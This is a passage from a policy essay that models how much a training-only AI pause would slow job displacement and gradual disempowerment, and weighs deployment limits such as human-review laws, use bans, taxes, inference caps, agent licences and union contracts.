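Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that current protests are too small to stop AI. He adds that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any interruption. He does not estimate how likely effective resistance is, so his argument justifies less confidence in the scenarios but not dismissing them.

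Kulveit and colleagues had already replied to a version of this objection, which holds that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. They argue that influence from one area can harm another as easily as help it. The tobacco industry used its money to shape laws and public opinion for decades. AI companies have a similar incentive to oppose regulation, and they become richer as AI spreads.

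Solving a problem in one area can also reduce people's influence in another. If AI took most people's jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, but the government would no longer depend on them for taxes and would have less reason to act in their interest.

The reply is strongest if people delay resisting. Strikes and tax revolts work while employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. With existing models, employers and governments still have those needs, so resistance on the scale Jedlička describes could succeed during a pause. Kulveit and colleagues are right that resistance would get harder as AI took over more of the work, but that process would have to go much further than 53%, and probably further than 34%, before ordinary people lost their economic leverage.

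Resistance also depends on people knowing that something has happened to them. Jedlička notes that whether AI caused a layoff matters less than whether the public thinks it did, and graduates who blame AI for their trouble finding work could become a political force even if remote work is the true cause. Delegated decisions are harder to notice. A job applicant whom a model ranks last usually doesn't hear back. People in Michigan did find out about MiDAS, because the state took their wages and tax refunds. They sued, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million.

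## Whether a training-only pause slows disempowerment

A permanent training-only pause would probably make little difference to displacement in its first few years and a large difference after twenty. In a simple model with invented but plausible numbers, the share of work taken over by AI after five years is 7.5% with the pause and about 12% without it. After twenty years the shares are 27% and 64%. A temporary pause achieves much less.

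### Displacement with and without a pause

The model counts work that AI can already do separately from work it becomes able to do later:

$$D(t) = F_0\,A(t) + \int_0^t f(s)\,A(t-s)\,ds$$

$D(t)$ is the share of all tasks that AI has taken over by $t$ years after the pause would start. $F_0$ is the share that models can do at the start, at acceptable quality and cost. $f(s)$ is the share that becomes feasible per year at time $s$. $A$ is the S-shaped adoption curve from earlier, which rises from 10% when a task becomes feasible to 25% after 5 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 20.

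Without a pause, the tasks that become feasible each year start their own adoption curve. A task that becomes feasible in year 3 is two years along its curve in year 5. A permanent pause removes the integral, which counts these new tasks, but doesn't change the first term, which counts the tasks that were already feasible when the pause began.

In the table, the initial feasible share, $F_0$, is 30%, between Cognizant's 10% for fully automatable tasks and McKinsey's 44% for nonphysical work. Without a pause, the feasible share rises by 5 percentage points a year for ten years, to 80%. With a five-year pause, the same rise begins in year 5. Every path starts with 3% of tasks displaced.

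| Path | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 11.6% | 28.4% | 63.6% | 80% |
| Permanent pause | 7.5% | 15% | 27% | 30% |
| Five-year pause | 7.5% | 19.1% | 52% | 80% |
| Permanent pause, adoption twice as fast | 15% | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| Permanent pause, adoption half as fast | 4.8% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
| No pause, adoption half as fast | 8.1% | 15.8% | 33.5% | 80% |

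The permanent pause does little at first because AI needs years to take over newly feasible tasks. Without a pause, another 25% of tasks would have become feasible by year 5, but those AI had already taken over would make up only 4.1% of all tasks. The pause prevents less than half of the displacement until almost year 13. After that it prevents a growing share, because it caps the eventual total at 30% of tasks.

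For the first ten years, halving the speed of adoption limits displacement almost as much as a permanent pause does. Later, the pause limits it more, because slower adoption only delays the rise to 80%. Doing both keeps displacement at 15% even after twenty years.

A five-year pause delays displacement by less than five years. With the pause, displacement reaches 19.1% about two and a half years later than without it, and 52% nearly four years later. Shorter pauses have little effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. If everyone's progress stopped for those six months, displacement in year 5 would be 11.0% instead of 11.6%.

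### How much depends on the starting point

Nobody knows $F_0$, so the next table varies it and leaves everything else as it was.

| Feasible at the start | Year 5, no pause | Year 5, permanent pause | Year 20, no pause | Year 20, permanent pause | Year-20 displacement prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6% | 2.5% | 45.6% | 9% | 80% |
| 30% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 63.6% | 27% | 58% |
| 50% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 81.6% | 45% | 45% |

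The pause prevents 36.6 points of displacement by year 20 in every row, but that is most of the total displacement only if existing models can do little. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. The index covers freelance projects, not the whole economy, but $F_0$ must have risen too. A pause cannot lower $F_0$, so anyone worried about displacement has a reason to want one early.

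The model also assumes that no new tasks become feasible during a pause. Better software, job-specific post-training and more inference would make some feasible anyway. If they added 1 percentage point a year for ten years, displacement under a permanent pause would be 8.3% in year 5, 17.7% in year 10 and 34.3% in year 20. The pause would still prevent nearly half of the displacement by year 20.

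Other simplifications matter less for the comparison. Every task has the same adoption curve, firms eventually automate everything they can, and people get no new tasks. Adoption of a task jumps to 10% the moment it becomes feasible, which slightly exaggerates the early benefit of a pause. More importantly, $D(t)$ measures tasks rather than influence, so it misses people who keep their jobs but stop making the decisions.

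### Anthropic's scenarios with capability held still

Other economists also separate capability from adoption. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, does so because checking, liability and integration keep firms from automating everything they technically could. Korinek, Jones and colleagues quantify both in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which presents three scenarios for the US economy up to the start of 2030. Anthropic's research institute published the paper in September.

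They multiply AI's reach by its diffusion. Reach is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, and diffusion is the fraction of the time that people use it for those tasks. For mid-2026 they put reach at 14% and diffusion at 10%, so AI plays a part in 1.4% of all work. Reach and diffusion then follow separate S-curves. The last column of the table shows what happens if a pause holds reach at 14% while diffusion continues as in each scenario.

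| Scenario | Reach in 2030 | Diffusion in 2030 | Work done with AI | Labor's share of income | Unemployment | Work done with AI if reach stays at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 59.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 56.1% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 45.2% | 11.9% | 8.4% |

These shares include work that people do with AI's help. AI alone does half of the work counted in the modest scenario, three quarters in the substantial one and 90% in the extreme one. In the substantial scenario, AI therefore does 9% of all work on its own by 2030. The simple model's no-pause path reaches 8.3% over the same three and a half years, so its invented numbers are at least within the range that economists consider.

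Holding reach at 14% prevents about half of the AI use in the substantial scenario, though use still quadruples from its 2026 level. In the extreme scenario, it prevents almost three quarters, and use still rises sixfold. Diffusion matters about as much as capability over this period. AI would play a part in 10% of work if the modest scenario had the extreme scenario's reach, and in 12% if it had the extreme scenario's diffusion instead.

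But 14% is too low an estimate of what existing models can do. Korinek and colleagues based it on Anthropic's observed exposure, which reflects how people used Claude in late 2025 and counts tasks with little use as zero. They took their three values for 2030 from the range of ratings published by Eloundou and colleagues, who were judging the language models of early 2023. Existing models might therefore reach 30% of tasks without further training, once people tried them on more kinds of work.

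A training-only pause would not rule out the modest scenario and might not rule out the substantial one. It would very probably rule out the extreme one, which requires AI that more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects and works almost entirely alone. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that the extreme scenario would likely require self-improving AI and fast adoption. Some economists who reviewed the work thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment. If they are right, a pause would rule out something that was unlikely to happen by 2030 anyway.

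Pausing could also make the substantial scenario worse for workers. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of the machines, even if the firm saves very little. Economists call automation "so-so" when it displaces many people for a small gain in productivity. If reach rose to 30% during a pause but AI's productivity gain stayed at its 2026 level, labor's share of income would still fall to about 56%, according to the paper's equations without the time people spend looking for jobs. The average wage would be less than 1% higher than without AI, compared with 2.1% higher in the full scenario.

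The scenarios differ very little before 2028, which fits the slow start in the simple model. They stop at 2030, before a pause would have had most of its effect. They leave out robots, recessions and politics. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes that the omitted politics includes any demand to pause AI.

### What GATE adds

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how investment in computing power leads to automation and economic growth. It measures AI systems by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better chips and algorithms. Once automation has taken off, the share of tasks that AI can do is

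$$f(C) = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} T - \Delta)}{\Delta}$$

Here $C$ is the effective compute behind the most capable system and $T$ is the amount needed to automate every task. $\Delta$ is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between takeoff and full automation, and $f_0$ is the share of tasks automated before takeoff. If $f_0$ were 30% and $\Delta$ were 7, each tenfold increase would make another 10% of tasks feasible. The 5 points a year in the no-pause path would then require a tenfold increase every two years.

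*GATE* lets users cap large training runs to imitate regulation. Computing power in the model goes either to training AI or to running it, so a cap leaves more for running it. This means more "digital workers" on tasks that AI can already do. It can also make new tasks feasible, because a system can make up for too little training, up to a limit, by using more computing power on each task. If the computing power needed rises in proportion to the missing training, a task that needs ten times as much training as anyone has done takes ten times as much computing power to run. In the example above, using that much would bring another 10% of tasks within reach without any new training.

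GATE is therefore a reason to expect a leaky cap. It is much weaker evidence about timing, because it has no adoption curve. In the model, a single planner uses AI for a task as soon as that is feasible and worth the cost, and the only delays come from the difficulty of building up chips and other capital. If real firms behaved this way, a pause would have no effect on the 30% of tasks that were feasible when it began, and AI would take over most of them almost immediately.

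### Faster displacement in the early years

A pause could increase displacement at first if developers moved their chips and engineers from training to deployment. With adoption twice as fast, AI would displace 15% of work in five years, compared with 11.6% without a pause. Displacement would remain higher with the pause for about nine and a half years.

A permanent pause would lower displacement in year 5 unless adoption ran at least about 1.6 times as fast as before. Adoption would have to run 2.3 times as fast to cancel the benefit in year 10. No adoption speed could cancel the benefit in year 20, because displacement cannot exceed the 30% that is feasible.

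Adoption seems unlikely to speed up by a factor of 1.6 across the whole economy. More chips and cheaper inference do little to speed adoption at a hospital worried about liability or an insurer whose files are on paper. A pause would also remove the boost that better models give to adoption. In software and customer service, where firms face fewer legal obstacles and already know how to use AI, adoption could plausibly speed up by that much. A pause meant partly to protect people in those jobs might therefore leave them worse off for several years.

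This is not a good reason to reject a permanent pause, because the extra displacement is temporary while the cap is permanent. It is a better argument against a two- or three-year pause with no limits on deployment, which could end before the cap had made much difference but after developers had put most of their effort into selling existing models.

### Whether a pause buys time

Supporters of a pause often say it would give society time to adapt. How much that time helps depends on whether institutions adapt faster than AI spreads during the pause. The simple model gives an upper limit on how fast AI would spread.

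| Path | Most work displaced in a year | Equivalent in full-time US workers |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4.1% | 6.3 million |
| Five-year pause | 3.7% | 5.6 million |
| No pause, adoption half as fast | 2.1% | 3.2 million |
| Permanent pause | 1.6% | 2.5 million |
| Permanent pause, adoption half as fast | 0.8% | 1.2 million |

If schools, employers and governments could find new roles for 3 million people a year, they could keep up during a permanent pause but not without one. If they could manage only 1 million, they would eventually fall behind on every path in the table. The five-year pause barely lowers the peak rate but delays it from around year 10 to around year 15.

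Those five years could be valuable because institutions have a harder time adapting to a technology that changes every few months. Legislators could write rules for AI that decides insurance claims without worrying that next year's models would make the rules obsolete. Courts could settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, and schools could see which skills employers still wanted.

But governments might not use any time a pause gives them. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in their extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep office and professional workers' income where it would have been without AI. No government has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology. After competition from Chinese imports hurt some American regions, the people who lost out were mostly not compensated.

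A pause would reduce the amount needed to compensate workers, but it might not make compensation easier. It would also reduce the economic gain from AI, and governments find it easier to share a large gain than a small one. In one variation on the substantial scenario, with harsher effects on workers and a limited supply of capital, compensating the same workers would take 84% of AI's addition to GDP.

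A slow start also reduces the pressure to act. If 7.5% of work had been displaced after five years, with few layoffs, a government could easily conclude that it had no problem, even though its officials might be handing more of their own decisions to AI. A government is most likely to use the time well if it knows at the start of the pause what it wants done by the end.

### The argument that existing models are too weak

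Perhaps none of this could lead to permanent disempowerment, because people still do many things that existing models cannot. Economic theory supports this for wages. Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reprints a summary of work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who find that if automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly finds that AI's share of income rises at first and then falls back if AI still needs scarce human thinking, but that people's share of the economy gradually vanishes once AI no longer needs them.

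The reason is that tasks depend on each other. An insurer with unlimited free claims decisions still needs someone to inspect a flooded house. Suppose AI can do a share $x$ of tasks in unlimited quantities, and everyone moves to the tasks that are left. With the moderately strong dependence between tasks that Korinek and colleagues assume, GATE's equations imply that the economy's total output of labor tasks can grow by at most a factor of

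$$\frac{1}{(1-x)^2}$$

The limit is about 2 at 30%, 25 at 80%, and 10,000 at 99%. If workers could not change tasks at all, the limit at 30% would be only 1.4. Below 100%, nothing gets produced if everybody stops working, so people as a whole keep the power to strike.

For the economy as a whole, this is a strong argument for a pause. If people keep their leverage as long as some essential tasks need them, stopping AI before it can do those tasks protects that leverage, however widely existing models spread. In the simple model, people still do 73% of tasks by year 20 under a permanent pause, compared with 36% and falling without one. If labor's share of income fell in proportion, it would drop from 60% to about 45% with the pause and to about 23% without it.

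The argument is weaker for particular groups and institutions. The formula applies to people as a whole, and a claims adjuster who has lost her job gains nothing from a house inspector's stronger position. A government also doesn't need AI that can do everything to read its citizens' messages or replace the staff who answer their letters. Existing models could greatly reduce people's influence over one office or agency while the economy still depended on human labor.

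Some tasks that seem to need people may also need them only temporarily. Korinek, in slides published by the Bank of England, lists trust in people, implicit knowledge, laws and slow diffusion among the "temporary technical and social barriers" that would preserve jobs even if AI could do everything. During a long pause, customers could get used to AI and lawmakers could drop rules that require a human signature. The share of work that needs people would then shrink even though the models stayed the same. But existing models seem unlikely to take over 99% of work this way, because they can't do physical work by themselves and still make many mistakes.

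### What happens when a pause ends

In the simple model, a five-year pause delays the start of the next rise in capability from year 0 to year 5, and everything then happens as it would have without the pause. In reality, researchers would have had five years to find better algorithms, and firms to reorganize around AI.

If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a training run after five years would achieve as much as one 243 times its size at the start. The MIRI draft would restrict the research that produces such gains, but a simple ban on large training runs would not, so developers might make up for the lost time as soon as that ban ended. The table compares this with the other possibility, that AI spreads twice as fast to tasks that become feasible after year 5 because firms have already connected it to their records and trained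 their staff.

| Path | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 28.4% | 63.6% |
| Five-year pause, then the usual rise | 19.1% | 52% |
| Five-year pause, then capability catches up at once | 25.4% | 61.5% |
| Five-year pause, later tasks adopted twice as fast | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| No pause, tasks from year 5 onward adopted twice as fast | 30.9% | 71.8% |

If capability catches up at once, the pause lowers displacement in year 20 by only about 2 points. The path with a pause followed by faster adoption should be compared with the last row, which has faster adoption but no pause, since firms would have reorganized around AI without a pause as well. Here too, the pause makes a difference of only 2 or 3 points by year 20. Displacement is higher than on the original path without a pause, but that path assumes slower adoption.

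Both results arise because a temporary pause leaves long-run displacement at 80%. The pause can only change how soon displacement reaches that level, and anything that speeds up displacement afterwards cancels some of the delay. Even so, the pause lowers displacement in year 10 by 3 to 9 points in each fair comparison, which could be worthwhile if governments used the time well.

By year 6 of a long pause, the imaginary insurer's model is deciding 60,000 claims a year. The firm has built the software, settled the legal questions and let most of its claims staff go. When the pause ends and a supplier offers a model that can decide 90,000, the insurer can switch within weeks. If the new model is unreliable, the firm can return to the old one, but it would be difficult to rehire enough staff to decide the claims themselves.

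The people deciding whether to end the pause would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their halt only after alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse. After that, they would want a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments could add conditions about unemployment and the concentration of power. A country could meet all the technical conditions and still have few people left who could run its tax office or insurers without AI.

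Governments also might not get to choose when the pause ends. Scher and colleagues warn that a country outside the agreement, or a secret project inside it, could start building superintelligence, and that leaders might feel they had to abandon the halt and build it themselves. Stronger models would then arrive suddenly in an economy where firms were ready to install them and people had already given up some of their bargaining power. A country would be better prepared for this than it is today if a long pause had kept enough people in practice, but it might be less prepared if AI had spread without limits during that time.

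## Deployment limits that could accompany a pause

A government that halted training could also restrict how people use existing models. These restrictions could slow adoption, permanently bar AI from certain work, or let AI do the work but leave the decision to a person.

| Limit | What it mainly affects | Who enforces it | How people evade it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required human decisions | AI's authority | Labor and data-protection agencies, courts | Reviewers approve decisions without reading them | Staff time, and sometimes worse decisions |
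| Bans on particular uses | The final extent of AI use | Professional boards, sector regulators | A professional signs whatever the model suggests | Better or cheaper service where AI does the job well |
| Taxes on AI revenue or computing | Speed of adoption | Tax authorities | Firms buy abroad or run open-weight models themselves | Uses that were only just worthwhile |
| Caps on inference | Speed and total amount of use | Inspectors at data centers | Firms switch to smaller models and more efficient software | Shortages for every kind of user |
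| Licences for autonomous agents | AI's authority | A licensing agency | A person fronts for the agent | Delays for agents that work well |
| Collective agreements | Speed and extent, until the contract ends | Unions and arbitrators | Employers move the work elsewhere | Higher prices or slower service |

### Laws that require a human decision

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), one of the newest deployment limits, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person has to corroborate the result, and the employer has to tell the worker in writing. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and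 witness interviews. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate.

The law does not define "primarily". But once someone shows that an employer used such a system to fire a worker, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If a proper review takes an hour of a manager's time at $50, an employer that considered only this penalty would save money by skipping reviews whenever its chance of having to pay was below 10%. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, so an employer could owe more than the penalty.

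Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, complaining that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using innocuous tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

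SB 947 restricts how employers fire people, but it doesn't stop employers from replacing them with AI. An insurer could still lay off its whole claims department because a model now does the work, as long as an executive made the decision. A companion law, SB 951, would at least make such layoffs visible. From January 2027, notices of mass layoffs caused by automation must list the jobs and the type of technology, under the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement." The notices won't cover jobs that firms stop filling, which so far seem to be more common than layoffs.

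Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, covers more kinds of decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, this right does not apply if the person expressly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorizes it. Even then, the person may have a right to human intervention.

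If the imaginary insurer qualified for the contract exception, its model could decide 60,000 claims a year, and staff would review only those where the customer asked for a person. If 5% of customers asked and each review took an hour, the insurer would need fewer than two reviewers instead of 33 adjusters.

According to EDRi (2026), a digital-rights campaign group, a recent European Commission proposal would have replaced Article 22's prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with a looser rule. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change, and Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the article as still in force. Britain has replaced its version. Under the British *Rights of the data subject*, an organization that makes significant decisions automatically must inform people and let them respond, contest the decision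 and get a person to intervene.

A firm cannot always escape these rules by adding a human reviewer who has no real influence on the decision. British law, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's human reviews of some drivers' dismissals had been little more than symbolic.

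*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that a person can understand and override their output and stop them safely. *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither duty applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the start date for AI in employment, education, credit and law enforcement from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of August 2, 2028. The high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not claims handling, so the imaginary insurer's model would probably fall outside it.

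### Whether human review changes decisions

If a review rule requires only that a person approve each decision, a firm can comply with very little staff time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had signed off on claim denials that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At 1.2 seconds each, the imaginary insurer's staff could approve 60,000 of the model's decisions in 20 hours a year. At 20 minutes each, they would need 20,000 hours, or about 11 full-time people.

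Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies could do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

Even careful reviewers can make decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

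A short calculation shows why. Let $e$ be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, $d$ the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

If the reviewer corrects half of the model's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions, review lowers a 10% error rate to 6.8% but raises a 2% error rate to about 3%.

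A pause would therefore help preserve the value of human review. Without one, models might improve until reviewers did more harm than good, and firms would have a fair argument for abolishing the requirement. If models stay fixed, a review that improves decisions at the start should keep doing so unless the reviewers get worse. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that they might, so they would need regular practice at deciding cases without AI.

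There is also evidence of people doing this job well. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They had their own information about each family, including what the caller had told them, whereas the Cigna doctors could hardly have used any information of their own in 1.2 seconds.

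This suggests that a rule should guarantee reviewers time, independent evidence and the authority to disagree. The AI Act guarantees authority but is weaker on time and independent evidence. It requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the work setting.

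California's requirement to corroborate is easier to check, because a prosecutor can ask to see the witness interview. But the reviewer may use only the data the system used, and so repeat its mistake. Planting errors is a better test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the choice regulators face between checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, and trials with real overseers, which cost much more.

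### Bans on particular uses

A ban reduces the total work that AI can take over, so its effect lasts even if adoption elsewhere is fast. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Another new law stops lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

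Both laws apply to licensed professions, where enforcement is easiest because the state already knows who the doctors and lawyers are and can take away their licences. A doctor can still sign a model's diagnosis without thinking, so these bans need the same kind of checks as required reviews.

A ban on something employers do privately is harder to enforce. From January 2027, California will forbid employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions. Workers may not know that their employer's monitoring software does this, although the companies that sell it usually have to advertise the feature to buyers.

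How much people lose from a ban on a use of AI depends on how good the alternative is. If AI can't diagnose patients alone, a patient who would otherwise see a good doctor loses little, but one who has to wait four months for an appointment could lose a great deal. With models fixed, new releases would not keep increasing this loss, so legislators could measure it and revise the ban.

### Taxes and caps

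*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, proposes progressive taxes on AI revenue to redistribute money and subsidize human participation in important sectors. Such taxes would do little to slow the replacement of routine office work, because the models cost so much less than the staff. If a model costs 25 cents per claim and saves an insurer $8 of staff time, the insurer would lose money by using it only if a tax raised its price more than 32-fold.

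The tax would matter more for work that takes a lot of computing power. At Fable 5.2's success rate on freelance projects, a client who paid $150 for an attempt would have $111 left to spend on checking it. A 50% tax on the attempt would reduce that to $36, and many clients might hire a person instead.

A tax on AI revenue would raise a modest amount at first. Based on Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, a 10% tax on its revenue would raise about $3.3 billion a year, or $3,300 for each of a million displaced workers. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports trying such a tax but asks how a government could identify AI income once most people work under AI direction. This is less of a problem with today's models, since developers invoice their customers. But a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own chips gets no invoice, so a government would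 also have to tax chips or computing.

A cap on inference would be harder to escape, at least for large operators. If inspectors were already monitoring data centers to enforce a halt to training, governments could use those inspectors to limit inference too. The world's capacity to run AI agents has been growing so fast that even a generous cap would soon restrict it.

But a cap would affect good and bad uses alike, and it might do the most harm to uses that give people more influence. Computing power costs more when it is scarce, and an insurer that saves $8 per claim could pay far more for it than a claimant who uses a free chatbot to write her appeal. She might lose access to her chatbot while the insurer kept its model. A government could set separate quotas for different uses, but inspectors would then have to look at what the models were doing. Firms could also do more within their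 quotas by using smaller models and better serving software.

### Licences for autonomous agents

Under a licensing scheme, an AI agent could act without supervision only after passing a test, and a regulator could revoke its licence if it did harm. California already licenses driverless cars this way. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, a few weeks after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. If a machine is safer than the people it would replace, delaying its use until it is licensed leads to injuries it would have prevented.

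A software agent is harder for police to spot than a driverless car, but it needs access to a bank account or an official's login to do much in the world. Banks could refuse large payments from unlicensed agents, and courts could refuse to enforce contracts those agents make.

Mowshowitz expects people to get around rules like these by acting as "sock puppets" who approve whatever an AI proposes. Some would, but with existing models the person signing would be liable for many mistakes, and would either charge for the risk or start reading what they signed.

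### The dockworkers' contract

Workers can also limit automation without a new law. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers at American ports on the Atlantic and the Gulf of Mexico, went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. In February 2025, its members ratified a contract that lasts until September 2030 and bans fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, but they have to agree on staffing with the union.

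The dockworkers are well placed to enforce the contract because they work next to the machines. In June 2024 the union broke off negotiations because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to process trucks without union labor. Shippers and their customers pay higher prices and perhaps get slower service, although the evidence that automated terminals handle cargo faster is mixed.

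Few office workers have this much bargaining power, because an insurer could have its claims decided anywhere, while a ship bound for Savannah can't easily unload in another country. Unions also have to negotiate early, because a strike does much less damage once a model is doing most of the work.

SB 947 exempts employers whose collective agreement explicitly waives it, provided the agreement sets pay and working conditions and protects workers against algorithmic discrimination. A weak union might give up the bill's protections in exchange for higher pay.

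### What governments can still control after an open-weight release

Nobody can recall a released open-weight model, because a copy can run offline without contacting its developer. Withdrawing the download or changing the licence affects only new users. In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to explore whether to require a "kill switch" for frontier models. A developer could use such a switch on the models it hosts, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running a copy without it.

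The hardware is also easy to hide. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-center chip. If the insurer used it for 60,000 claims a year, and the model read 5,000 tokens on each of 50 turns per claim, it would process about 480 tokens per second around the clock. One chip could probably manage that. The MIRI draft treaty would monitor only clusters larger than 16 H100s, so the insurer could process all of these claims on hardware below the threshold.

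Governments can still restrict released models. They can regulate large-scale hosting, because a company that runs a model for millions of customers needs data centers and has to advertise. They can also regulate commercial use by requiring firms to record which models they use and accept liability for the results.

Legislatures can also decide what legal effect a model's output has. For example, a law could make an insurer's refusal of a claim invalid unless a named employee had reviewed the file and could explain the decision. The insurer could still run any model it liked, but it would have to pay any claim it refused without that review. Such a rule would not restrict individuals who run models at home. That gap matters much less for gradual disempowerment than for biological weapons, because those individuals have no power to refuse an insurance claim or cut off a pension.

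### Stopgaps and the problem of coordination

Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight, limits on AI's autonomy and restrictions on AI ownership of assets, but they expect these measures to "serve mostly as stopgaps". Limits reduce the value AI can produce, and the larger the reduction, the more firms gain by evading them. Limits also work badly if only some countries adopt them, and the most powerful economies might then be the ones where people have lost the most influence.

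Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He asks why anyone who thinks countries can't coordinate to pause AI development would expect them to coordinate against its deployment, which he calls "a way harder problem". A general limit on deployment would have to stop everyone who finds AI useful, rather than just the few companies a pause has to stop. He also doubts that overseers would be much use if they didn't understand the decisions and knew that arguing with the AI could get them replaced.

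Recent history partly supports Mowshowitz. California's governor rejected a broad law and signed a narrow one, and the EU postponed its oversight rules by 16 months before they applied. But legislatures have passed limits on deployment, while no government has ordered a halt to frontier training. Mowshowitz compares a pause with stopping deployment in general, and it is much easier to agree on limiting deployment for a few kinds of decision.

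Limits on AI use in hospitals, courts, tax offices and insurers are easier to enforce because these institutions have addresses, keep records and deal with people who complain. Many of them also have no foreign competitors. If the French tax office keeps its human inspectors, French taxpayers cannot switch to a cheaper one abroad. Foreign competition is a much stronger argument against limits in translation, software and design, where customers can buy from a country without them. Governments would therefore have a better chance of protecting people's influence over public institutions than of protecting jobs in traded services.

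If models stop becoming more capable, the pressure to evade the limits should also weaken. The model costs 25 cents per claim, so making it free would add only 25 cents to the insurer's saving of $8. Without a pause, the reward for breaking the rules would grow as models learned to decide more claims and made fewer mistakes. Mowshowitz's doubts about overseers also apply mainly to AI far more capable than people, and he says his objections set aside true superintelligence, which would make enforcement even harder. Reviewers can still find plenty of mistakes in the work of existing models.

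Deployment limits would still come under pressure during a pause. Firms would have years to find loopholes, and developers with nothing new to sell would have strong reasons, and plenty of money, to lobby against limits on their existing models. But stopgap limits would be more useful during a pause because they would not have to keep up with rapid progress. A review rule that would become pointless after three years of such progress might work for the whole of a ten-year pause.

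### A pause, limits or both

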